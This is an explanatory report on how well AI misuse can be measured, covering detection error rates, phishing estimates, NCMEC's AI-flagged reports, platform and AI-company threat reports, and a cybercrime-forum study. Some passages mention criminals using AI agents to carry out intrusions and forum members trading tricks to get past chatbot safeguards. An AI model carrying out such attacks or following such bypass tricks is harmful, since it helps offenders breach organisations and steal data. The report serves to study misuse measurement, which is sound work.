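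People can barely tell cloned voices from real ones. Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked listeners to judge whether recordings were human or AI-generated. The listeners judged 42% of the cloned voices and 38% of the real ones to be AI-generated. A report that a voice "sounded like AI" is therefore almost worthless as evidence if the person making it is no better at telling the difference than these listeners.

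People do a little better with images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online quiz in which people made about 287,000 judgements, with about 12,500 taking part. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. A detection program that the researchers tested on the same kind of images was right more than 95% of the time.

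Judgments about whether text is AI-generated depend heavily on who or what makes them. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, Ansari (2026) reviews how universities have responded to students' use of AI and concludes that detection software is unreliable. Of the 23 policy documents in the review that take a position on such software, 16 reject it and one requires it. Ansari also notes that detectors often misclassify work by people writing in a second language. In a 2023 test, Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average labelled 61% of them as AI-generated. This matters for fraud as well as for exams, because many scammers write in a second language.

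Some judges do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles, half of them AI-generated, to five people who frequently used language models for writing. The majority vote was wrong about only one article. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested made very few mistakes on longer passages. AI text can therefore sometimes be recognised, but an investigator usually has a short message rather than an article, and rarely has five experienced judges to vote on it.

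People in all of these tests were also told to look for AI. Practitioners have other things to look for, and in most caseloads AI is much rarer than in a quiz. But they may have evidence that quiz players lack, such as a file's history or the suspect's phone. The best way to find out how well practitioners spot AI is to slip known AI work into a real caseload without telling them.

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which University of Reading researchers invented 33 students and submitted answers written by GPT-4, then a leading language model, to take-home exams in five psychology modules. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, missed 94% of the AI submissions, or 97% if detection required them to mention AI specifically. The AI answers also scored about half a grade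 boundary higher than those of real students.

Sensitivity was therefore about 6% at best, far below the rates in the quizzes. Part of the reason may be that some markers had suspicions but saw no point in reporting them without proof. The exams took place in 2023. Since then, markers have become more alert and models have become better at writing, so the rate today could be higher or lower. To estimate how many real students had used AI, we would also need to know how often markers flagged honest work.

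### The AI-written share of phishing email

Email companies can run a detector over many thousands of messages, so they don't have to rely on what victims notice. Their estimates still range from below 1% to above 80%.

| Source | Emails examined | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt, a phishing-training company | About 386,000 malicious emails that got past filters in 2024 | 0.7–4.7% |
| Barracuda, an email security company, with Columbia University | Business email compromise, April 2025 | 14% |
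| Barracuda, with Columbia University | Spam, April 2025 | 51% |
| KnowBe4, a security-training company | Phishing emails, September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |

Some of this gap comes from differences in the emails themselves. Barracuda's two figures come from the same project and the same month, yet the AI share of spam is more than three times that of business email compromise. Spammers need a lot of text, while someone impersonating an executive may need only three sentences. Filters may also stop AI-written emails more or less often than others, so the AI share of emails that got through can differ from the share of all emails sent.

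Studies also define AI use differently, so an email that a criminal drafted and a chatbot polished might count in one study but not in another. KnowBe4 counted emails that showed "some use of AI", which can include far more than emails that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

The measured share of AI use also depends on whether researchers count emails or campaigns. Suppose nine criminals each send 1,000 copies of an email they wrote themselves, and a tenth criminal uses a chatbot to produce 90,000 variants. AI then wrote 91% of the emails but was used in only 10% of the campaigns.

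The last difference is in the detectors. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written emails, it will flag about 5% even when no criminal uses AI, which would account for Hoxhunt's whole range. Barracuda and its partners assumed that people had written nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they treated any that the detector flagged from that period as false alarms. This is a good way to measure specificity, at least for older emails, but it does not measure sensitivity, because nobody has a comparable set of criminal emails known to be AI-written.

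Barracuda's figures are the most credible of these because of its method, but they cover only spam and business email compromise that one company caught. All the estimates are more than a year old, and the share of these emails written with AI has very probably grown. None of the estimates measures how many people lost money to an AI-written email.

### Correcting for known errors

Even fairly good judgement produces mostly false alarms when AI cases are rare. Suppose a fraud team handles 10,000 cases and offenders used AI in 2% of them, or 200. The team catches half of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

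- of the 200 AI cases, it flags 100;
- of the 9,800 other cases, it flags 490;
- it therefore flags 590 cases, or 5.9%.

Only 100 of the 590 flags, about one in six, are correct. The team has missed half of the cases that involved AI and still reports almost three times the true share of AI cases.

Flagged cases are also a poor guide to trends. If AI use doubled to 4% of cases, the team would correctly flag 200 cases and wrongly flag 480, which is 6.8% of all cases. The number of flagged cases would rise by only about 15%, even though misuse had doubled. If AI use stopped, the team would still flag 5% of cases.

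In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. It works for any yes-or-no judgement:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the share of cases the team flags minus the share it would flag if no case involved AI. The denominator is the rate at which the team flags AI cases minus the rate at which it flags others. For the fraud team, sensitivity is 0.5 and specificity is 0.95, so the true share is (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.45, or 2%.

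The correction recovers the right answer here because the error rates are exactly right. If the team has to guess them, the same 5.9% can lead almost anywhere:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 95% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 97% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 99% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 94% | −0.2% |

Specificity matters most, because very few of the cases involved AI. Raising the assumed specificity from 95% to 99% multiplies the estimated share of AI cases by five. The true share can't be negative, so a negative estimate means either that an assumption is wrong or that chance has distorted the flagged share.

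Testing the team is much better than guessing, but a small test gives only a rough estimate of its false-alarm rate. Suppose its members review 100 cases known not to involve AI and flag five. Their false-alarm rate is then probably between 1.6% and 11.3%. The corrected share would be about 9% at the lower rate and below zero at the higher one, so the test could not show that any AI cases existed. To measure a share as small as 2% precisely, the team would need to review thousands of known cases.

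The uncertainty also depends on the number of cases in the original count. Even if the team knew its error rates exactly, flagging 5.9% of 500 cases would leave a 95% range for the true share of roughly zero to 6.6%. With 10,000 cases, the range would narrow to about 1–3%.

The formula is least reliable when people can barely tell AI from other material. For the cloned voices, sensitivity was 42% and specificity 62%, so the denominator is only 0.04. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share would then move the estimate by 25 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 100%, people flag AI cases no more often than others. The denominator is then zero, and the flags provide no information about the true share.

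An error rate measured in one setting may also be wrong in another. The Reading markers caught a far smaller share of AI exams than Russell and colleagues' judges did of AI articles, and a rate measured on last year's voice clones may not hold for this year's. Within one caseload, investigators may recognise celebrity deepfakes easily but rarely recognise AI-written emails. Applying one pair of rates to both would give the wrong total whenever the mix of cases changed.

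Nobody appears to have measured these rates for complaints to the FBI. If the specificity is 97.8%, the correction reduces the FBI's AI share from 2.2% to zero.

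## What platforms report

Online platforms can use software to look for abuse in everything users upload, so they do not have to wait for victims to complain. Transparency data, the counts that platforms publish or file with an official body, therefore seem to avoid the main weakness of practitioners' reports. The counts are also far larger. When online companies become aware of child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, only about 170,000 of them from members of the public. The FBI's complaint centre, which covers every kind of online crime, received about a million complaints that year.

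Much of the detection relies on hashes, short codes that software calculates from images and that work like fingerprints. NCMEC shares a list of more than 12 million hashes of known abuse material, and companies that choose to use the list can compare every upload with it. On such a service, the chance of detecting a known image may be close to 100%, but the chance for a newly generated one is close to zero because its hash is not yet on the list. Some companies therefore also run classifiers, programs designed to detect abuse in unfamiliar images.

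A platform also knows how many accounts it has and how many files people upload, so it could publish a rate as well as a count. The tipline's totals have no such denominator. They pool reports from just over 300 companies, five of which filed more than 75% of them, so a change of practice at one company can move the national total. The files also include many copies. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique.

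Changes in the law can move the totals even more. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 8,480 platform reports of child sex trafficking for 2023 and 105,877 for 2025. NCMEC attributes this twelvefold rise to a 2024 law that made such reports compulsory. In Europe, a legal change in December 2020 stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material. Reports concerning EU countries then fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). A temporary exemption later allowed scanning again, but it expired on 3 April 2026, so a fall in European reports this year would not be evidence that abuse has declined.

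### One checkbox for several things

NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in 2023, when it counted 4,700. It counted 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the tipline had received 485,000 in the first six months of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", as Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave a lower total of 440,419 for the same six months, up from 6,835 a year earlier. An NCMEC official said that the organisation's statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

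The tipline's reporting form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical instructions define the flag as meaning that a file's content "is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". In practice, as the Stanford interviews described earlier had already found, companies used it for a range of things, including:

- an abuse image that a user had made with AI;
- a written request for such an image, whether or not the AI complied;
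- an existing abuse image that a user had uploaded as part of a prompt;
- a known abuse image in data that a company had collected to train a model.

Only the first of these necessarily involves an AI-made image, and the last involves no misuse of AI. A company can explain what it means in a free-text box, but is unlikely to when software is filing hundreds of thousands of reports.

### What Amazon had found

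A January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, also published by The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, found that Amazon's reports came from scanning data it had gathered to train AI models. Amazon's software compared this data with hashes of known abuse images and reported the matches. A spokesperson for Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports for the first half of 2025 therefore did not concern AI-generated images.

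The spokesperson also said that Amazon had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". Matching software can treat two images as the same even if their hashes differ slightly, which helps it find cropped or compressed copies. A threshold that allows bigger differences finds more copies but also matches more innocent pictures.

By the end of 2025, NCMEC had received 1.5 million AI-related reports, 1.1 million of them from Amazon. Amazon staff then reviewed the matches. In a letter replying to Senator Charles Grassley's questions about the reports, Amazon (2026) stated that 1,093,671 of its 1,098,047 training-data reports (99.60%) were false positives, which it retracted. It confirmed the other 4,376 as abuse material.

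The software may have been very accurate by ordinary standards. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If that was two billion, the software raised a false alarm for about one item in 1,800, a specificity of 99.95%. It still produced 250 false alarms for every real abuse image, because real ones were rare in the data. The fraud team in the previous section had the same problem, although its false-alarm rate was much higher and the offence was much more common.

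None of Amazon's million reports recorded a case of AI misuse. Even the 4,376 confirmed images were ones that other people had put on the public web, and Amazon found them while trying to keep them out of its models. The total therefore can't be read as a minimum count of AI misuse, however many real cases the system missed.

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the day the Bloomberg story appeared, urging it to replace the single checkbox with more specific options and to correct the public misunderstanding. By then a press release for a Senate bill had repeated the claim that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the Stanford team had predicted the confusion. Pfefferkorn also asked why NCMEC had not found out sooner. Amazon's AI division had filed an average of 84 reports a day in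 2024 and was now filing more than 2,000.

NCMEC replied that it was early in a multi-year project to modernise its reporting system, which would allow more detailed reports. But it said that companies decide what to include, and that Amazon had left out both the files and their hashes. NCMEC had learned about the false positives only the week before. Federal law requires companies to report but does not specify what reports must contain, according to The Washington Times (2026).

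A form with a "found in training data" option could have prevented the main misunderstanding, though it would not have made Amazon attach the files. NCMEC could also have separated Amazon's reports from the rest in September 2025, as it did the following March. It already knew how many had come from Amazon and that they contained too little information to act on.

### What the other reports described

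In May 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a web page that it has since revised, sorted the reports for 2025 that had not come from Amazon's AI division:

| What the report described | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate such material | more than 30,000 |
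| Users using AI "to engage or alter" an abuse file, with no text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | more than 133,000 |

These rounded figures add up to about 330,000, but subtracting 1.1 million from 1.5 million leaves about 400,000. By August 2026, a revised version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* no longer included Amazon's reports and gave a total of "more than 400,000". It also put the unclear group at more than 200,000, which nearly closes the gap. NCMEC could not say what part AI had played in about half of the remaining reports.

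Some AI companies send reports with particularly little information. NCMEC lists xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI among the companies for which more than half of reports lack enough information to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC says xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

Only the table's second row consists entirely of reports about users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. Its 7,000 reports are about 0.5% of the original 1.5 million, or just under 2% of the revised total. The unclear group may contain many more of these reports.

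The 145,000 reports in the largest clear category are hard to interpret because NCMEC has described them in different ways. In its March 2026 summary, NCMEC said users were altering or manipulating abuse files. In its annual report, it gave a figure of 182,000, the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000, for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material. But the wording on its web page, "to engage or alter", could also cover someone who uploaded an old abuse image to a chatbot and typed nothing. That person has committed a serious crime, but may not have tried to make a new image.

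Childlight, a child-safety research institute, compared the revised total of 400,000 reports for 2025 with the 4,700 for 2023 and calculated a rise of more than 8,400%. IBTimes UK used the figure in its headline, *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026), and added in the full version that children were being "Targeted Through Fake Images". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), Childlight had itself cautioned that reporting practices can make AI-generated material appear to surge.

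The starting point is also very low because NCMEC only gave companies a way to flag AI-generated files on the form in October 2023, so they could use it for at most three months of that year. The 2024 figure may depend heavily on one company. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn, and if it ticked the AI box on all of them, they made up almost half of the 67,000.

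Nobody has published a breakdown of the 4,700 reports. If they all concerned AI-made images, the closest 2025 match would be the 7,000 reports in the table's second row, an increase of about 50%. If a large part of the unclear group also concerned such images, the increase could be more than twentyfold. AI-made abuse material has very probably become more common since 2023, but the size of the increase cannot be determined from these reports.

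### The images companies failed to label

Platforms have also failed to label AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 of the images and videos in tipline reports as AI-generated, while companies had labelled just over 11,000 files that way. If the staff were right, and their count includes every file the companies had labelled, the companies identified only about 7% of the AI-generated files they sent. The percentage would be lower if the staff missed fakes that look like photographs.

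Companies ticked an AI box more than a million times but labelled only 11,000 files. This is probably because Amazon's reports had no files attached, so they added nothing to the file count. Most other platforms leave that labelling to NCMEC and the police.

The staff labels also give a rough idea of AI material's share of the caseload. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files in 2025. Even if all 158,000 AI labels dated from that year, they would make up only 1.1% of the total. The share among all the files that platforms report is probably lower, because software recognises copies of older images so that staff can concentrate on newer ones. A small share can still involve severe harm. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025 as direct victims of AI-made abuse material, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

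People who examined individual files corrected the automatic counts in both directions. Amazon's reviewers removed 99.6% of its reports, while NCMEC's analysts found 14 times as many AI-made files as the companies had labelled. More automatic reports would not have revealed either error. But NCMEC also included Amazon's reports in the total it called alarming, even though Fallon McNulty, who runs the tipline, told Bloomberg that her team had been "really clear" with Amazon that nobody could act on them.

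### Counts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

A count from any other platform raises the same questions about what the company counted, what total the count should be compared with, and whether anyone outside the company checked it.

OpenAI filed 75,027 tipline reports in the first half of 2025, about 70% of the AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon. It had filed only 947 in the first half of 2024, according to TechStory. The number of reports rose 79-fold in a year, but the number of images and other items in them rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average fell from more than three items per report to about one, so a good part of the increase in reports may come from how OpenAI divided its findings into reports.

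OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) for the first half of 2026, up 69% on the year before. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or image, and that it files an extra report when it has more to say about a very serious case, so the total is not a count of offenders. It does not give the number of users behind the reports or the number of uploads its software examined, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. NCMEC reviews the reports, but OpenAI's totals do not show how many it confirmed.

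Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans increased more than sixteenfold in a year, but a ban does not necessarily mean that someone misused AI. For the first period, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with its models. From the second period on, Anthropic (2026) also listed its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use its products. A programmer who logs in from an unsupported country can therefore count the same as a fraudster. A single spammer may also open thousands of accounts. Anthropic does not say how many bans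 fall under each rule, or how many accounts it has.

Appeals are the only published check on these decisions, and Anthropic decides them itself. In its latest figures, 11% of appeals succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). The error rate across all bans is probably lower than 11%, which would be about 1.2 million accounts, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers do. But the rise in the success rate from 3% to 11% suggests that the new bans include more mistakes, or at least more borderline cases.

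Anthropic's child-safety figures used to count pieces of content and now count reports. It reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, when it relied on hash matching, and filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, by which time it also used a classifier. Of those reports, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from the classifier. Most of the reports therefore concern known abuse images that someone uploaded to Claude, not new ones made with it. Anthropic publishes its investigations of particular malicious users separately, in its threat reports.

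In a December 2024 statement about that year's major elections, Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its services. This figure has two advantages over a count of bans: it has a denominator, and outside fact-checkers judged the individual items. But Meta did not publish the two counts used to calculate the percentage.

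As worded, the figure seems to count only AI content on political and social topics in the numerator, but misinformation on every topic in the denominator. If a fifth of the items fact-checkers rated were about politics, the AI share of political misinformation could have been almost 5%. Like any share of fact-checkers' cases, the figure depends on what they choose to check. It also gives a false post with ten million views the same weight as one that hardly anybody saw. Image and video generators have improved greatly since 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to elections today.

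### Sampling the images from Grok

Outsiders can sometimes sample a platform's public content instead of relying on the platform's own count. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this in January 2026, when users were getting Grok to make the sexualised images described earlier. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images Grok had posted on the social network X over 11 days from 29 December 2025, and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones.

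About 65% of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million sexualised images in total. About 100 (0.5%) appeared to sexualise children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the larger estimate, which has a 95% range of about 30,000 images on either side. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only about 100 images, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors also matter much more for the rarer category. If a tool wrongly flagged one image in 400 as showing a sexualised child, it would produce 50 false alarms in the sample, half the number of images found. A person therefore has to check each flagged image.

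The 3 million images are not all cases of AI misuse. The group's definition included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The group did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so some of the images may show adults who had asked for them or people who do not exist. The images averaged about 11,000 an hour, well above the earlier estimate of 6,700, but the two estimates covered different periods and may have used different definitions of a sexualised image.

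The sample also can't show how many people were victims, because a user could ask for dozens of versions of the same photograph. To estimate that, researchers would have to group the images by the person depicted and find out whether that person had agreed. Sampling would not work for a nudify app or a private chat, because outsiders have no complete set of images to sample from.

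## What AI companies' threat reports show, beside incident responders and criminal forums

Outsiders cannot sample private chats, so most of what the public knows about criminals' use of chatbots comes from the companies that run them. These companies can see the instructions that an offender typed, which police officers and fraud investigators rarely see, but they usually know much less about what happened next.

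### From a flag to a published case

At Anthropic, automated safeguards and a Threat Intelligence team pick out suspicious accounts. Investigators work out what the user was doing, and the company bans the account. Staff then decide which cases to publish.

Threat reports describe few of the people who misuse AI. Suppose that 100,000 people use AI to help them break into computers in a year, and that 30,000 of them use one company's models. If the company detects a tenth of those, it bans 3,000. If a fifth of the banned users leave enough detail for analysts to reconstruct what they did, 600 could be included in a study, and the company might describe ten in a threat report. Even if all ten descriptions were accurate, readers could not estimate the 100,000 from them without knowing what fraction remained after each step.

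What companies choose to publish also affects which kinds of misuse readers hear about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". In one, a suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations. In another, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took about 200 of its customers' data.

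Anthropic also writes that in most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or directed the work instead of just answering questions. Staff picked these cases partly for their novelty, so this does not show that most misuse is autonomous. If autonomous attacks became routine, they might appear in fewer threat reports because they would no longer be novel.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic published a more systematic count in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user did, matched the summaries to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

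Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short summary of the study, describes the 832 as "just a subset" of the accounts the company banned in that period. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, for all kinds of reasons. Some press coverage wrongly reported that 67% of all banned accounts were preparing cyberattacks.

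The 67% may not hold for all the accounts that Anthropic banned over cyberattacks. Guru and colleagues included an account only if they had enough detail about its activity to map the techniques. Someone who spends weeks building malware with a coding tool leaves more to analyse than someone who asks for one phishing email. Suppose Anthropic had banned 5,000 accounts over cyberattacks, of which 1,000 had developed malware. If the analysts had enough detail on 56% of the malware developers but only 6.8% of the others, the study would contain 560 malware developers and 272 others. Malware developers would then make up 67% of the study but only 20% of the bans.

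The study also found that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They think part of it is real, because more users were asking for help with work inside networks they had already entered.

Better detection could in principle explain the entire increase in the higher-risk share. For example, the same 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk users might be active in both halves of the year. If the company catches 10% of each group in the first half, it finds 100 low-risk and 50 higher-risk accounts, so 33% are higher-risk. If it still catches 10% of the low-risk users in the second half but 25% of the higher-risk users, it finds 100 low-risk and 125 higher-risk accounts, and the higher-risk share rises to 56%.

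Some real increase seems likely, since AI models improved a great deal over the year. But the score depends partly on how much the model contributed to the harm. The same people making the same requests could therefore score higher because Claude had become more useful to them, which would make them more dangerous without any increase in their number.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their main evidence is the change in risk scores, which describes the make-up of the sample, not the number of attackers. Repeating the comparison next year will be harder because Anthropic is using the results to tune its detection towards high-scoring behaviour. That change alone could put more high-risk accounts in the next sample.

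### Who is missing, and who should not be there

A company does not see what people do on a rival's service or with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without another company reading the prompts. Bans may push some offenders to these alternatives, so a company's count of malicious users could fall while overall misuse stayed the same.

An AI company's detectors will also miss people whose requests look innocent. A fraudster who asks for help with a shop website or a script that sorts emails may give no sign of a crime. An absence of cases is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing what the models can do for attackers. But some offenders may have escaped detection, and Mythos was at first available only to selected organisations.

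The number of accounts a company catches does not show how many people were using them, and some may belong to victims. According to Anthropic, the criminals linked to ShinyHunters stole access keys for AI services during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A count of malicious accounts could include the account of the company whose key was stolen.

Some accounts in the tally may also not involve deliberate misuse. Guru and colleagues designed their score to register even an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a working attack tool while experimenting. That makes sense for a company deciding what to block, but anyone counting offenders would have to exclude such accounts. The score adds its components instead of multiplying them, so an account can also score highly with no known victim. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning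 a case is, not whether an attack would succeed.

Companies can see more of the outcome when AI agents carry out an intrusion themselves, because the agents' activity passes through the company's systems. Anthropic could report, for example, that the suspected Russian operators had taken more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. For some other cases it had only the offenders' word. One group said it could remotely control the charging current of home electric-car chargers, and Anthropic reports this as a claim.

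### How other companies choose their cases

Other companies' threat reports select cases differently, so it makes little sense to add their totals together. OpenAI counts "networks", and said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024. A network can be a handful of accounts or a large organisation. The figure includes only the cases OpenAI chose to report, and there is no total of users or investigations to compare it with.

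For its January 2025 analysis, Google looked at how government-backed groups it already tracked were using Gemini. This is a good way to learn what known groups do with AI, but it leaves out criminals nobody is tracking. Google reported that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of all use by the influence operations it examined, a share with a clear denominator. Because that share describes the activity of known groups, it cannot be used to estimate what fraction of influence operations, or of Gemini users, were Iranian.

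Microsoft can sometimes observe the same offenders from the victims' side. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat analysts had already described in July 2026 how the Russian operators stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's account helps confirm that the operation happened, but it does not add another case to the count.

### What breach investigators can count

Incident responders start from the victim instead. Verizon compiles its annual breach report from data supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers. According to Verizon, the 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including the 22,000 confirmed breaches mentioned earlier. These cases involve a much wider range of offenders than one AI company's users, but the report includes a breach only if someone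 discovered it and brought it to a contributor.

The breach records are poorly suited to counting AI use. Verizon converts them into a shared vocabulary with seven main types of action, such as hacking, malware and social engineering, none of which is AI. If an intruder gets in with a stolen password, the record lists a stolen password whether or not a chatbot helped. Similarly, the misreported 31% covers software vulnerabilities exploited with or without AI.

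Verizon's main figures on attackers' use of AI come from a joint analysis with Anthropic. The analysis covers 793 people who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026 and whom Anthropic penalised for breaking its rules (Munera, 2026, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Guru and colleagues say Verizon's report includes some of their results, and they studied 832 accounts from almost the same months. The two groups must overlap heavily, so Verizon's figures don't independently confirm Anthropic's.

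Munera reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 people, or seven at most, rated as high or critical risk. If both analyses used the same categories, nearly all the accounts that Guru and colleagues placed at "medium risk or higher" were medium, and the rise in that group's share from 33% to 56% was mostly a shift from low to medium risk. Much the same data could therefore alarm or reassure a reader, depending on which of the two publications they saw.

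Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was "operational", meaning that attackers were using it to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. When they sought AI help with malware, the median technique already had 55 known malware examples. Less than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

This is good evidence about what the 793 people wanted from Claude, but it is not a finding about the 22,000 breaches. Verizon's summary also calls AI-augmented malware "a common occurrence" without saying how many breaches involved it. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon warned the conclusion might already be obsolete, and that the data did not cover Mythos.

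Responders can count attacks much more easily when the attackers reveal themselves. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that ransomware was involved in 42% of the incident response investigations carried out by the security company's managed service in 2025. Verizon's figure was 48% of breaches. The two figures are fairly close because ransomware gangs leave a note demanding money. Both are shares of caseloads and probably exceed ransomware's share of all intrusions, since a company whose files are locked has a pressing reason to call for help.

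Ransomware gangs also post the names of many of their victims on public websites, which gives researchers a source independent of any responder's caseload. Rapid7 counted 8,835 such posts in 2025, up from 6,034 the year before. AI misuse has no equivalent source, because attackers have no reason to announce which chatbot they used.

Surveys of victims nevertheless give figures for the use of AI in attacks. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 for IBM. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that more than one in four had experienced an attack that used AI, up 56% on the previous year, which implies about one in six the year before.

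Some of these organisations may have had clear evidence, such as a deepfake video. Others may only have suspected AI, so part of the increase may reflect growing suspicion. The wording has also become stronger. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) suggests in its title that AI produced the breaches, but the attackers may have used AI for very little. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the one-in-four figure does not describe organisations in general.

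### What offenders tell one another

Researchers can also read what criminals write to each other, a source that doesn't depend on a victim or an AI company noticing anything. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, but analyses only a small part of it. A keyword search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

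Even that number includes threads that are not about AI, because keywords such as "model" and "prompt" have many other uses. Only 11 of the 122 topics that the researchers' software identified concerned AI. Two researchers coded 3,203 threads by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

They found that AI had changed hacking little. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and mostly kept using ready-made scripts, while skilled forum members used chatbots much as they had used search engines and reference sheets. AI made more difference to low-profit bulk work, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Safeguards also seemed to help, as members complained from late 2024 that tricks for getting around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days.

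An update to July 2026 found that mass use of Claude for coding had begun in January, mostly for ordinary programming. A language model had selected 548 of the update's 575 threads. Hughes and colleagues had selected most of their earlier sample in a similar way, but also included 600 threads chosen by other methods. They warned that the model's selections alone would have been "wholly misleading", because they over-represented discussions of AI coding and missed other uses altogether.

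That bias should make AI coding look more important than it is, so it does not weaken the finding that hacking had changed little. But the update could easily have missed new uses in fraud. The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that closed groups and larger operations may behave differently.

Much of their argument depends on what forum members did not discuss. They reason that if AI gave hackers a big advantage, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on it. This is a fair point, since these communities sell almost everything else. But their paper also describes members who asked for AI-driven bots and were told to use mainstream companies' products, so a black market may be missing because anyone can buy a chatbot subscription.

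The number of posts about a technique can fall either because forum members have given up on it or because it has become routine. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may have happened because the method worked and people no longer needed advice.

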